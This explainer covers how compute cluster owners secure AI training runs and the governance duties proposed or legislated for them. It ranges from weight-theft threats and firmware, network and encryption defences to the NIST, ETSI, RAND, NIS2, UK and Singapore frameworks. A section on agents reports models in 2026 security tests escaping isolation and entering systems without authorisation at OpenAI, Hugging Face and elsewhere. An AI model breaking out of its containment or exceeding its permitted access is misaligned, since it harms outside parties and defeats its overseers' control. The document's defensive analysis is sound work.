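# Compute cluster owners: their role in securing large AI training runs and their possible governance duties

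## Clusters, their owners and the companies that train on them

A compute cluster is a set of AI chips linked by a fast network so that they can work together on one task. Companies that build large AI models train them on clusters of tens of thousands of these chips, and many of those companies rent the machines. In those cases, the cluster owner, meaning the company that owns the chips and servers, is responsible for part of the security of a model it did not make, and it knows something about who used the machines and how much. Since about 2023, researchers and governments have proposed building on this role by legally requiring owners to secure their clusters, report them, identify customers, check what customers run, and refuse or cut off some of them.

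### What a training run needs and what it produces

A training run is the computation that produces a model. The developer (the company that trains the model) starts with a very large set of random numbers, called weights, and a large body of text, images or other data. The chips work through the data in batches. After each batch, they calculate how every weight should change to make the model's predictions slightly better, exchange the results over the network and update the weights. This goes on for weeks or months.

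Training suits accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's H100 that do many simple multiplications and additions at once. Each server, or node, holds several accelerators, and linked nodes form a cluster. The data centre is the facility that houses the cluster and supplies its power and cooling. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a paper on what the law might require of companies that supply computing power, says that training a large system requires chips in one physical place. The chips need to be together because they exchange results after every batch of training data, so the whole cluster runs only as fast as its slowest chip or link.

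Owners have since tried to connect several sites, with mixed results. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX), ran into network delays and mismatched chips when it connected its Colossus 1 site in Memphis to its other data centres. The company then rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a competitor that develops the Claude models, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

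A run also needs storage for the training data and for checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through so that a hardware failure loses the developer hours of work instead of weeks. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model if they have enough chips. Two trillion weights at two bytes each take up four terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A late checkpoint is nearly as good as the final weights, so the weights are worth stealing well before the run ends.

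The unit for the size of a run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. One way to get the total starts from the hardware:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds

Several laws set thresholds in FLOP (floating-point operations), so it matters who can count them. One way to estimate a training run's total is from the hardware. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so if 100,000 of them achieve 40% of that for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, they perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The total can also be estimated from the model. A common approximation is six operations per weight per token, where a token is a word or a piece of one, so training two trillion weights on 26 trillion tokens also takes about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A cluster owner can make the hardware estimate roughly from its own records without seeing the model,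 but the model estimate requires figures that the developer has and the owner usually lacks.

Developers also use clusters for inference (running finished models for users) and for experiments that never become a product. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill on serving customers, according to calculations from its prospectus in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Most of the rest went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic manages all its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so an owner cannot tell from a rental contract alone whether its customer is training a model at any given moment.

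### Who owns what, and who signs with whom

In the simplest arrangement, the developer owns its cluster. Meta owns the Prometheus site and trains its own models there, so it needs no rental contract. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, similarly trains on its parent company's clusters.

These arrangements can change quickly. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only large independent developer that owned most of the chips it used, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026 the same company began renting chips to Anthropic. The contracts covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips at two Memphis sites, along with the associated processors, storage and network. Anthropic kept ownership of its models and data, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*, which drew on SpaceX's prospectus. The two companies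 have since enlarged the deal. Either side will be able to cancel on 90 days' notice once the fixed periods end in January and March 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*.

More often a developer rents from one of the large cloud companies. Amazon owns the chips at New Carlisle, Indiana, and Anthropic uses them under a long contract with a minimum payment. Anthropic has committed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion through 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity, and Google at least $114.5 billion through 2033, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all invest in Anthropic and compete with it. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that they might put their own computing needs first and might "gain insight" into its business, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567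 billion on compute*. Any duty on owners to look more closely at what their customers do has to take that worry into account.

A third group of owners, the specialist AI clouds or "neoclouds", do little except rent out accelerators. CoreWeave is a prominent one, and Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* puts its contracts with OpenAI at $22.4 billion. CoreWeave depends on other companies for buildings. Core Scientific, for example, is the developer of the data centre at Denton, Texas, according to Lockwood, who keeps a public list of large AI sites. CoreWeave's customer may also be another cloud. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft takes capacity from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers. In that case, the owner of the chips has no contract with the company that trains the model.

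Finally, at some sites different companies own the building, own the chips and run the daily operation. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, the infrastructure company Crusoe built the campus at Abilene, Texas, the first site of OpenAI's Stargate programme. Oracle owns the chips. OpenAI has a contract with Oracle, which has its own contract with Crusoe.

Anthropic has begun to divide the supply of its computing among more parties under a programme it calls Anthropic Direct. It leases chips itself and places them in dedicated buildings that another company runs for it. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) identifies Fluidstack as a company that Anthropic pays for development and operation. The chip leases run five years, and some of the power and building contracts run twenty. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding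 It Up*, traced two more parties through other companies' filings. One is TeraWulf, which has leased out about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky for twenty years. The other is a financing vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. It has about $35 billion of debt, most of it guaranteed by the chip company Broadcom. These contracts may not all concern the same campus, but they show how many parties can be involved in supplying one developer's machines.

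They also show a difficulty in drafting rules. A financing vehicle exists to hold assets and debt, while the people with keys to the building and passwords to the management software presumably work for the operator. A duty placed on "the owner" could fall on a company that cannot carry it out. For this reason, Heim and colleagues use a wider term, "compute provider", for any firm that makes computing power available to developers. They include companies that supply only themselves, since a developer could otherwise escape the rules by calling its use internal.

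### How concentrated ownership is

Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google is the largest owner, with around a quarter of the capacity sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. The figures leave out chips smuggled into China, and they credit a whole cluster to one company even where outside investors own part of it.

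Concentration is lower among individual sites. Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing hardware. The five largest by power each have a different owner and together account for about 28% of that total. The table shows these five sites and the users Epoch AI listed for them in mid-2026. Its last column converts different kinds of chip into the number of H100s with the same peak speed at 8-bit precision.

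| Site | Owner of the chips | Users | Power for computing (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

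For scale, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The order of the rows is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, still had Colossus 2 in second place at 946 megawatts. Epoch AI also expects only about four in five of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site's size doesn't show how large any training run there is, because an owner can divide the site among several customers and many jobs. The ranking also goes out of date quickly, because the record for the largest site by computing capacity has doubled about every seven months since August 2024.

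The list of users differs from the list of owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five leading developers used at the end of 2025. OpenAI comes first at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, followed by Google DeepMind at 1.6 million, Anthropic at 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory at 1.0 million and SpaceXAI at 0.6 million. The ranges are wide, and Google DeepMind could easily have used more than OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the capacity they use, but on these middle estimates they account for nearly half of the five developers' total. A large part of the most advanced AI work therefore ran on hardware that the developer did not own.

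Rules for a dozen or so owners would cover most of the machines that matter, which is fairly convenient for a regulator. But most AI computing probably does not go to the leading developers, as Epoch AI also points out, so an owner would have to pick out a few customers of interest from many others.

### Four roles for compute providers

Heim and colleagues published their proposal in March 2024. They compare compute providers to banks and airlines, private companies that already keep records, check identities and turn people away because the law tells them to. Their case rests on the small number of providers and on the nature of the hardware. Chips are physical things that an inspector can find and count, and their owner can deny access to them. They propose four roles:

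- Securer: the provider protects premises, hardware and networks. For example, it keeps one customer's machines isolated from another's, so that nobody can reach across and copy the weights.
- Record keeper: the provider keeps basic data on who its customers are and how much computing they use. After an accident, investigators could use these records to trace which company trained the system.
- Verifier: the provider actively checks what a customer has declared. If a developer claims to have trained several small models, the provider checks that the pattern of use fits and that the machines did not in fact spend the time on one large model.
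- Enforcer: the provider limits or withdraws service. It might withhold the machines for a run above a certain size until the developer proves that it has notified the government.

In this scheme, reporting to the government is separate from keeping records. A provider might keep records for years and hand them over only when a court or statute requires it, or it might have to report every very large run as it happens.

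Heim and colleagues thought some of the four roles were more practical than others. They judged record keeping and cutting off a customer's account highly feasible, since providers already do both, and they thought providers could probably recognise a very large training run from data they already collect. They considered ordinary security good enough against opportunistic attackers, provided customers did their part, but not against experts with money and patience. They thought providers could not check what data or code a customer uses without looking inside the customer's work. They conceded that developers might move to countries with looser rules, or split a run among several providers to avoid detection.

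The paper's worked example was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Contracts like those of Anthropic Direct can also now divide the four roles among companies that barely deal with one another. The landlord controls physical access to the site, the operator has the usage records, and the company that leases out the chips may be the only one with a contractual right to take them back.

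Providers already do some of this work without being legally required to. They guard their buildings because customers insist on it, and they meter usage to bill customers. A legal duty would bind careless providers as well as careful ones, and would still apply when a large customer objected. Lawmakers would have to decide which of the four roles to require, and of which company in the chain.

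## What the owner of a cluster controls during a training run

During a training run, the developer decides what the machines compute, while the cluster owner, or the operator working for it, controls most of what they depend on: the building, electricity, firmware, network and usually the disks. Each side can undo the other's precautions, so Heim and colleagues describe security as a shared responsibility.

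Attackers may want quite different things from a cluster, and a defence against one harm may do nothing about another. There are five to keep apart:

- Theft of weights. The thief copies terabytes of data and can then run the model without having paid to train it.
- Theft of training methods. The thief takes code, settings or ideas that would help a rival train a similar model. These may come to a few megabytes, or fit in someone's head.
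- Tampering. The attacker changes the data, the code or a saved checkpoint, so that the finished model works badly or does what the attacker wants in certain situations.
- Interruption. The attacker stops the run or destroys its results, without needing to read anything.
- AI agents acting outside their limits. An agent is a model that can take actions such as running code or opening network connections. Here the trouble comes from a program that the developer itself started.

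Model weights are easier to defend than ideas because nobody can memorise terabytes or pass them on in conversation, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS that draws on 21 experts. Tampering has had less attention than theft. The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, points out that data-centre standards don't even have common terms for events such as checkpoint manipulation.

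### The building and its power

The operator of the building decides who can enter it, and may not be the owner of the chips. An intruder could steal a drive containing the model's weights, attach a device to a server or cut a cable. The developer can vet its own staff, but the technicians who handle the servers usually work for someone else, and they are constantly on site to make repairs. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, says that hardware in the densest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly.

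Only the company in charge of the building can put up walls and cameras or search people as they leave. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending against the most capable state attackers, proposes entrances that stop one person from slipping in behind another. Nobody would work alone near the most sensitive machines, which would sit in shielded racks. The shielding is meant to contain the faint signals that electronics give off, which an attacker can sometimes measure to work out secrets such as encryption keys. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against this kind of attack.

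The owner also buys the equipment. Someone who tampers with a server, cable or cooling unit before delivery gains a way into the cluster that the developer will probably never notice, because the developer rents machines that are already installed. Thiergart and colleagues propose that buyers test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, to check that the security features work as the maker claims.

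Power and cooling have their own control systems, which the operator of the building normally runs. An attacker who breaks into them gets no direct access to the weights but can stop the run. If the run uses 100,000 chips and saves a checkpoint every three hours, a sudden stop wastes at most 300,000 chip-hours, plus the computing time lost while the site is down. The developer chooses how often to save checkpoints, but only the operator can keep outsiders away from the cooling controls or install backup power.

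Iranian drone strikes in March 2026 showed how badly an attack can disrupt commercial data centres. Amazon's cloud division said that drones had "directly struck" two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it (Fortune, 2026). The strikes damaged buildings and disrupted the power supply, and water used to fight the fires did further damage, according to Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* (2026). All three sites went offline (Kahn, 2026), and Amazon told customers to expect a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

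Amazon also advised customers to move their work to other regions. This works for a website or a database, which can run on a few servers almost anywhere, but a developer in the middle of a large training run may not find a large enough spare cluster. The developer can at least keep recent checkpoints at another site, so that a strike delays the run without destroying the work already done.

Fences and guards don't protect against drones, so the owner's most important decision here is probably where to build. IAPS expects many AI data centres to be built outside Western countries, partly because energy and permits are hard to get in the West, and considers them especially vulnerable there. The strikes are evidence only about interruption, not about how easily someone could steal weights from a site in the same region.

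### Firmware and the management network

Each server contains a small second computer, the baseboard management controller. Staff use it to restart the server, update it and read its temperature remotely. It works independently of the server's operating system and connects to a separate management network. The owner or operator normally controls both this computer and the network.

An intruder who gets into this network can change how servers start and replace their firmware, the built-in software that runs before the operating system. They could then read or alter a customer's work, or switch off many servers at once. Guo and Tomlinson rank firmware attacks among the most significant threats to AI data centres, because malicious firmware can survive a disk replacement and a full reinstall.

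A developer that rents its machines can do little to secure their firmware. It may install its own operating system, but that system runs on top of the existing firmware, which an earlier customer with full control of the server may have tampered with. The owner therefore has to check or restore the firmware between customers. It also has to keep the management network separate from the internet and from customer networks. When it buys servers, it can choose ones with a hardware root of trust, a component that verifies each piece of software before letting it run.

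### Sharing machines with other customers

Cloud companies often divide a physical server into several virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. The owner runs the software that keeps them apart. A flaw in that software could let one customer read another's memory or interfere with that customer's job.

Sharing can also leak data without a break-in, for example if an accelerator's memory still holds traces of one customer's work when the next customer starts using it. Guo and Tomlinson mention research in which an attack on the memory of GPUs, the type of accelerator Nvidia makes, made a model substantially less accurate. The owner is responsible for clearing the memory between customers and fixing the isolation software.

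A developer that rents whole servers avoids many of these problems, but it may still share the building, storage system and management network with other customers. Epoch AI, for instance, lists three companies as users of Colossus 2, and at least two of them compete with each other.

The owner has its own reason to keep control of this layer, since a customer might run malicious code. Guo and Tomlinson call this a three-way "trust dilemma" among users of AI services, the companies that own the models and the data centre's operators. Giving the developer complete control of the machines would solve the developer's problem but make the operator's worse.

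Faulty hardware can also produce wrong results. Some chips have manufacturing defects that make them return wrong answers without any error message, and during a long run a developer might struggle to tell these errors from tampering. The owner can more easily find such chips because it sees the same hardware run many different jobs and can remove suspect machines for testing.

### The network and the way out

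The owner also runs the cluster's internal network. Someone might reconstruct parts of the model by reading the network's traffic, or damage the model by changing that traffic. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerators themselves to encrypt it.

Owners that connect several sites must also protect long cables outside their fences. Thiergart and colleagues propose securing these links with two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. They are unsure whether this would be enough against a state attacker.

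A thief who breaks in remotely also has to get the data out. IAPS distinguishes three routes: the main network, the management network and covert channels. The developer can set firewall rules on the machines it rents, but an intruder with administrator rights there may be able to change them. The owner controls the physical links where data leaves the site and can install equipment there that caps the rate of outgoing traffic, whatever the software on the servers sends.

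A worked example shows what such a cap does. Two trillion weights at 2 bytes each take up 4 terabytes, or 3.2 × 10^13 bits, and the time to send them is:

seconds = bits to send ÷ bits per second

Copying the weights out takes about 53 minutes at 10 Gbit/s and about 3.7 days at 100 Mbit/s. The table also includes a slower limit and two smaller targets: the same weights stored at lower precision (half a byte each) and 10 megabytes of training code.

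| Limit on outgoing traffic | Weights, 4 TB | Less precise weights, 1 TB | Training code, 10 MB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 53 minutes | 13 minutes | 0.008 seconds |
| 100 Mbit/s | 3.7 days | 22 hours | 0.8 seconds |
| 1 Mbit/s | 370 days | 93 days | 80 seconds |

The cap stretches a theft that could take 53 minutes, and be finished before anyone looks at the logs, to 3.7 days. That gives the people watching the network several shifts in which to notice unusual traffic and cut the link. The cap also works when nobody has noticed the break-in or can recognise the stolen data, which is why Thiergart and colleagues treat it as the hard limit behind all their other defences against theft of weights.

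Limiting how much data a cluster can send out protects the weights only on the assumption that they are much larger than anything the cluster legitimately sends. This is plausible for text. At about 4 bytes per token, a cluster that produces a million tokens a second sends out 32 Mbit/s. A cluster that produces video needs a much higher limit, so a thief can take more data without being noticed.

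The cap also slows legitimate copying. A developer that wants an off-site checkpoint in case of a drone strike would wait 3.7 days for each copy. Thiergart and colleagues propose moving such copies on encrypted drives instead. They concede that training across several sites may be infeasible under their rules. Some owners are now linking sites because one site cannot supply enough power.

As the last column shows, no practical cap protects training methods. A cap also doesn't prevent tampering or interruption, or stop someone from walking out with a drive. A rival can still ask the finished model a very large number of questions and train a copy on the answers, because the cap has to let those answers through. The owner also has to apply the cap to the management network, or a thief will use that instead. The owner's staff can raise the cap, so the developer still depends on their honesty.

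### Storage and encryption keys

The owner usually supplies the disks that hold the training data, the code and the checkpoints. An intruder with access to these disks finds the weights in their most convenient form, as complete files. The intruder could also alter a checkpoint so that the run continues from a damaged model, or delete everything.

Encrypting the disks protects against some of this, depending on who holds the keys. If the owner holds them, anyone who takes over the owner's key system can read the data, and perhaps a court with power over the owner can too. If the developer holds them, someone who steals a disk can't read it.

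Encryption keys do not prevent deletion, but the owner can set up the storage so that nobody, including a customer's own administrators, can erase backups for a fixed period. To detect tampering, the developer can store a cryptographic fingerprint of each checkpoint where the owner cannot access it, then check the checkpoint against that fingerprint before resuming the run.

The developer still has to let the servers use its keys during training. In practice, a chip must decrypt data to compute with it, and anyone with enough control over the server can then read the decrypted data from memory.

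### What confidential computing changes

Confidential computing is hardware protection for data during this step. Nvidia has offered it on accelerators since the generation that includes the H100. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, examined the H100 version, which also relies on protection built into the server's Intel or AMD processor. In outline it works like this:

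1. The processor creates a virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that belongs to that machine alone. The owner's software can start or stop the virtual machine but cannot read what is in it.
2. The virtual machine and the accelerator agree on temporary keys, which protect the data that passes between them. The accelerator decrypts the data inside its own package.
3. The accelerator proves that it is genuine. Each chip carries a unique secret key from the factory, and it signs a report on its state with another key that derives from such built-in secrets. This step is called attestation.
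4. The developer checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificates. If everything is in order, it releases the keys to its data.

The developer no longer has to trust the owner's administrators or the software they run, but it does have to trust the chipmakers, whose work it can't easily check. Nvidia keeps much of the design secret, so Gu and colleagues had to infer parts of it from patents and from messages they intercepted between components.

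The scheme also depends on the secrets inside the chips staying hidden. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted a root secret from one older line of AMD server processors using software alone. Attestation from an affected machine is weak evidence, because someone with that secret could forge it.

Confidential computing would have other limits even if the chips had no flaws. It cannot prevent interruption, because anyone who controls the server can still switch it off. A large training run uses thousands of accelerators, but Gu and colleagues could test only one at a time because their server did not support the protection across several. Thiergart and colleagues report that the isolation of the accelerator's memory still depends on the server's processor on Nvidia's later Blackwell chips.

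*TEE.fail*, published in October 2025 by researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secrets from current Intel and AMD processors despite this protection. SecurityWeek reported that the attack also undermined Nvidia's attestation, which relies on the processor as its starting point for trust.

AMD and Intel do not consider this a fault in their products. AMD does not plan to fix it because it never promised protection against physical attacks, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel (2025) took the same position.

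As a result, who has access to the machines matters again. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) argues that waiting for better hardware is unrealistic for now, so customers need proof of which organisation manages a server. Sakurai, who works for a Japanese company with a confidential-computing laboratory, proposes that each organisation sign a certificate for every processor it manages. A customer could then check that its work is running on one of those machines and not on an attacker's. In tests on two cloud services, the extra check took about five milliseconds.

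This proves who manages the machine but not that the manager is honest or careful. Sakurai's scheme assumes that the organisation keeps attackers from physically reaching its own servers. If a developer rents from a competitor, as Anthropic does from SpaceXAI, confidential computing would mean that fewer of the owner's staff could read the weights. Remote administrators would lose that ability, but a skilled technician standing at the server might keep it. The developer would still need guards, cameras and rules about working in pairs, which only the owner or operator can provide.

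### The developer's code, accounts and agents

The developer controls its own code, the software libraries it builds on and its employees' accounts. An intruder with a stolen login can read the training methods, copy checkpoints or change the data, and this activity looks like normal customer use to the cluster owner.

Harmful code can also arrive with ordinary software. Guo and Tomlinson recall that in December 2022, attackers slipped a malicious component into the software that PyTorch, a widely used framework for training models, depends on. An owner that sees only rented servers running a job is unlikely to notice this. It can, however, keep access records where neither the customer's staff nor an intruder using their accounts can erase them. The developer has to do most of the other security work, including deciding who may start a job and what each job may access.

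AI agents make those decisions harder. Guo and Tomlinson class agents as insiders because agents act on their own within the system. In July 2026, several models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities with some of their safeguards reduced. The models broke into parts of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

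Anthropic reported three incidents of its own that month, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. Anthropic says the tests ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data. That separation protected Anthropic but not the outsiders whose systems the models entered. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It later acknowledged that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

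In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave a Claude model internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

In the OpenAI case, the developer's own isolation and monitoring failed. In Anthropic's three incidents, a third party's test environment failed to contain the models, and Anthropic had not foreseen what they would do. Better locks or firmware at the cluster would not have corrected these failures.

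A block on internet access that the owner enforces outside the developer's systems might have helped in some of these cases, since a mistake in the developer's settings would not have lifted it. But the owner can't tell which jobs should be offline unless the developer declares them in advance. The block would also have made no difference at the UK institute, where the testers wanted the model to have a connection.

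## Security standards and whether they should bind owners

There is plenty of general guidance on computer security, but little of it concerns the clusters that train AI models. Guo and Tomlinson write that there are no established standards or best practices specifically for AI data centres. In 2026, NIST in the United States and ETSI, a European standards body, published technical documents that begin to fill this gap, but owners are not required to follow them. The laws that do bind owners deal mainly with keeping services running, and much less with preventing model theft.

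### What NIST proposes

NIST published its draft, SP 800-239, in July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. The draft analyzes threats and makes some basic recommendations, and NIST intends to write full guidelines later.

Guo and Tomlinson start from supercomputers, because NIST already has a threat analysis and a set of security controls for those. They divide an AI data centre into four zones:

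- The computing zone holds the servers, their accelerators and the network that joins them.
- The data storage zone holds training data, checkpoints and finished models.
- The access zone is where users, administrators and outside data come in.
- The management zone holds the systems that schedule jobs, configure machines, keep logs and watch for intruders.

They then look for differences between an AI data centre and a supercomputer that make the existing controls inadequate. One is in the access zone. A supercomputer mostly serves people who log in to run a job, while an AI data centre may also answer requests from the public and fetch outside data while doing so. Ordinary controls check whether a user may call a certain function or open a certain record, but they are poor at judging a long free-form prompt, which may be an attempt to misuse the model or one of thousands of harmless-looking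 questions a rival is asking to train a copy.

Auditing is another gap. A traditional auditor checks a system on a particular day, but in an AI data centre the data and models change all the time. Guo and Tomlinson want automatic logs wherever anyone handles the data, and records that trace data from its arrival to its effect on the weights.

Their other recommendations include:

- "zero trust", which means checking every user, device and program each time instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network;
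- a person's approval before a model goes into use;
- recovery methods that repeat only the lost part of a training step when a server fails;
- for some high-security sites, a limit on the rate of traffic in and out, like the cap that Thiergart and colleagues propose.

In the draft, Guo and Tomlinson describe the "trust dilemma" among users, model owners and operators, but they do not say which of the three should carry out these measures at a rented cluster. Some of their advice works only if the operator and the developer are the same company. They expect operators to keep the records that trace data through to the weights, and data centres to detect attempts to copy a model by querying it. A company that rents out bare servers normally sees neither the training data nor the queries.

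The draft guidelines also recommend confidential computing, which hides data from the operator. An operator that cannot see the data would struggle to document how it affected the weights, so the final guidelines will have to specify which company keeps which records. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a client note from the law firm Wiley, urged companies to ask NIST for flexibility about responsibilities. It also predicted that the draft would shape what others expect of data centres, even though compliance is voluntary.

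The draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site's perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and staffing to a separate NIST project. Developers that rent their machines have the least control over these areas, so the guidance that owners most need is still to come.

### What ETSI requires

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033, 2026) is more concrete. Like other technical specifications, it separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). To claim conformity, a company has to meet only the requirements.

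Under the requirements, a platform must use a secure boot process, which checks software before running it, and the manufacturer must disable the platform's debugging ports. The platform must also keep models and datasets confidential in storage and in transit, and prevent customers from accessing each other's content. It must provide a service that detects faults and attacks during training and resumes the run afterwards.

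Several of the measures that would best protect against theft of weights are only recommendations: customers should manage their own encryption keys, and the platform should control abnormal network traffic, prevent anyone from changing logs, and separate customers by hardware instead of software. A supplier could hold all its customers' keys, put no limit on outgoing traffic and still conform. By contrast, recovery of an interrupted training run is a requirement.

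ETSI addresses the specification to platform designers, but a cluster may not have a single designer. The owner may buy servers from one company and network equipment from another, then leave the operating system to the customer. The specification's ban on remote access with root privilege, meaning full administrative control of a machine, also suits the rental business poorly, because developers that rent whole servers usually have that access. Owners could presumably give customers narrower rights, though developers might find the machines harder to use.

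### RAND's five security levels

Neither document specifies how capable an attacker a cluster should be able to withstand. The usual yardstick for this comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation. They defined five security levels by the attackers each should probably stop:

| Level | Attackers | Rough scale of the attack |
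|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

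The levels cover only the theft of weights. A drone strike could still take a level 4 cluster offline. When a developer rents a cluster, its weights are about as secure as the weaker of the two companies' protections. If a developer meets level 4 in its own offices but trains on a level 2 cluster, a single professional hacker might be able to steal the model from the cluster.

Developers have since adopted the levels for their own planning. In February 2025, Google DeepMind began using them in its Frontier Safety Framework to set out how well it should protect models with particular dangerous capabilities.

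In 2024, Nevo and colleagues thought security level 5 was out of reach. Thiergart and colleagues have since tried to specify it in detail in a draft standard named after the level. An owner would need to plan for measures such as the standard's shielded racks before building. Level 5 is now better defined, but owners cannot yet order it from a supplier.

### NIS2, the UK bill and Singapore's new law

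The EU's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, binds cloud and data centre providers of medium size and above. Member states must write it into national law. Article 21 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures, including risk analysis, supply-chain security, backups, access control and, where suitable, encryption. After a significant incident, the provider must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. For the larger providers, national law must set a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

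A 2024 EU regulation specifies which incidents count as significant for these companies. For a cloud provider, they include a complete loss of service for more than 30 minutes and a suspected attack that compromises the confidentiality of data related to the service. A cloud company that discovered the theft of a customer's weights would therefore probably have to report it.

NIS2's category of data centre services excludes in-house facilities that a company runs for its own purposes. The category would therefore cover a company that rents out a cluster in the EU but not a developer that runs an identical one for itself, even though a model stolen from either cluster could do the same damage.

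The UK's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would impose similar duties. It would extend 2018 regulations that already cover energy, water, transport, health and cloud services. The government added data centres to match the scope of NIS2, according to Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. The bill had reached report stage, a late stage, in the House of Lords, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. It was still a bill on 11 November 2026, when HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) described the government's plans to strengthen it. On 19 October, one of those plans became an amendment intended to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

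According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the bill applies to data centres with at least 1 megawatt of capacity for computing equipment, or 10 megawatts if the company uses the site only for itself. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise them. Ten megawatts would power very roughly 7,000 H100s with their servers and network. A training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which takes 100,000 such chips 90 days, would take 7,000 of them about three and a half years. A site below the threshold would be too small to train a very large model in a reasonable time, so the bill would cover any British cluster that could, including a developer's own.

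The bill might not cover the right company, though. It defines a data centre service as the structure that houses the equipment, together with its power, cooling and security systems. At a site like Abilene, where one company built the campus and another owns the chips, that definition fits the building's operator. The chip owner might come under the separate rules for cloud services. Where a cloud company runs its own buildings, both sets of rules could apply at once. Microsoft has asked for an explicit exclusion so that it does not have to comply twice for the same operations, according to Mondaq.

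Singapore has gone further and made large data centres apply for licences, under a law its parliament passed on 7 October 2026. The law applies to sites that need at least 10 megawatts and to companies that earn at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore. Together, these account for about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres. The regulator can fine them S$1 million or 10% of their turnover in Singapore, according to The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*.

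All three laws mainly aim to prevent interruptions to services. The Singaporean minister argued that many digital services rely on the same data centre, so a single failure can disrupt all of them. Licence holders will have to plan for fires, floods, power cuts and faulty settings. On its *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* page, the UK government mentions switching on lights, getting safe water from the tap and keeping the health service running. These laws still help AI developers, because the same locks and access controls also hinder thieves. NIS2 and the UK regulations also include confidentiality in their definitions of security.

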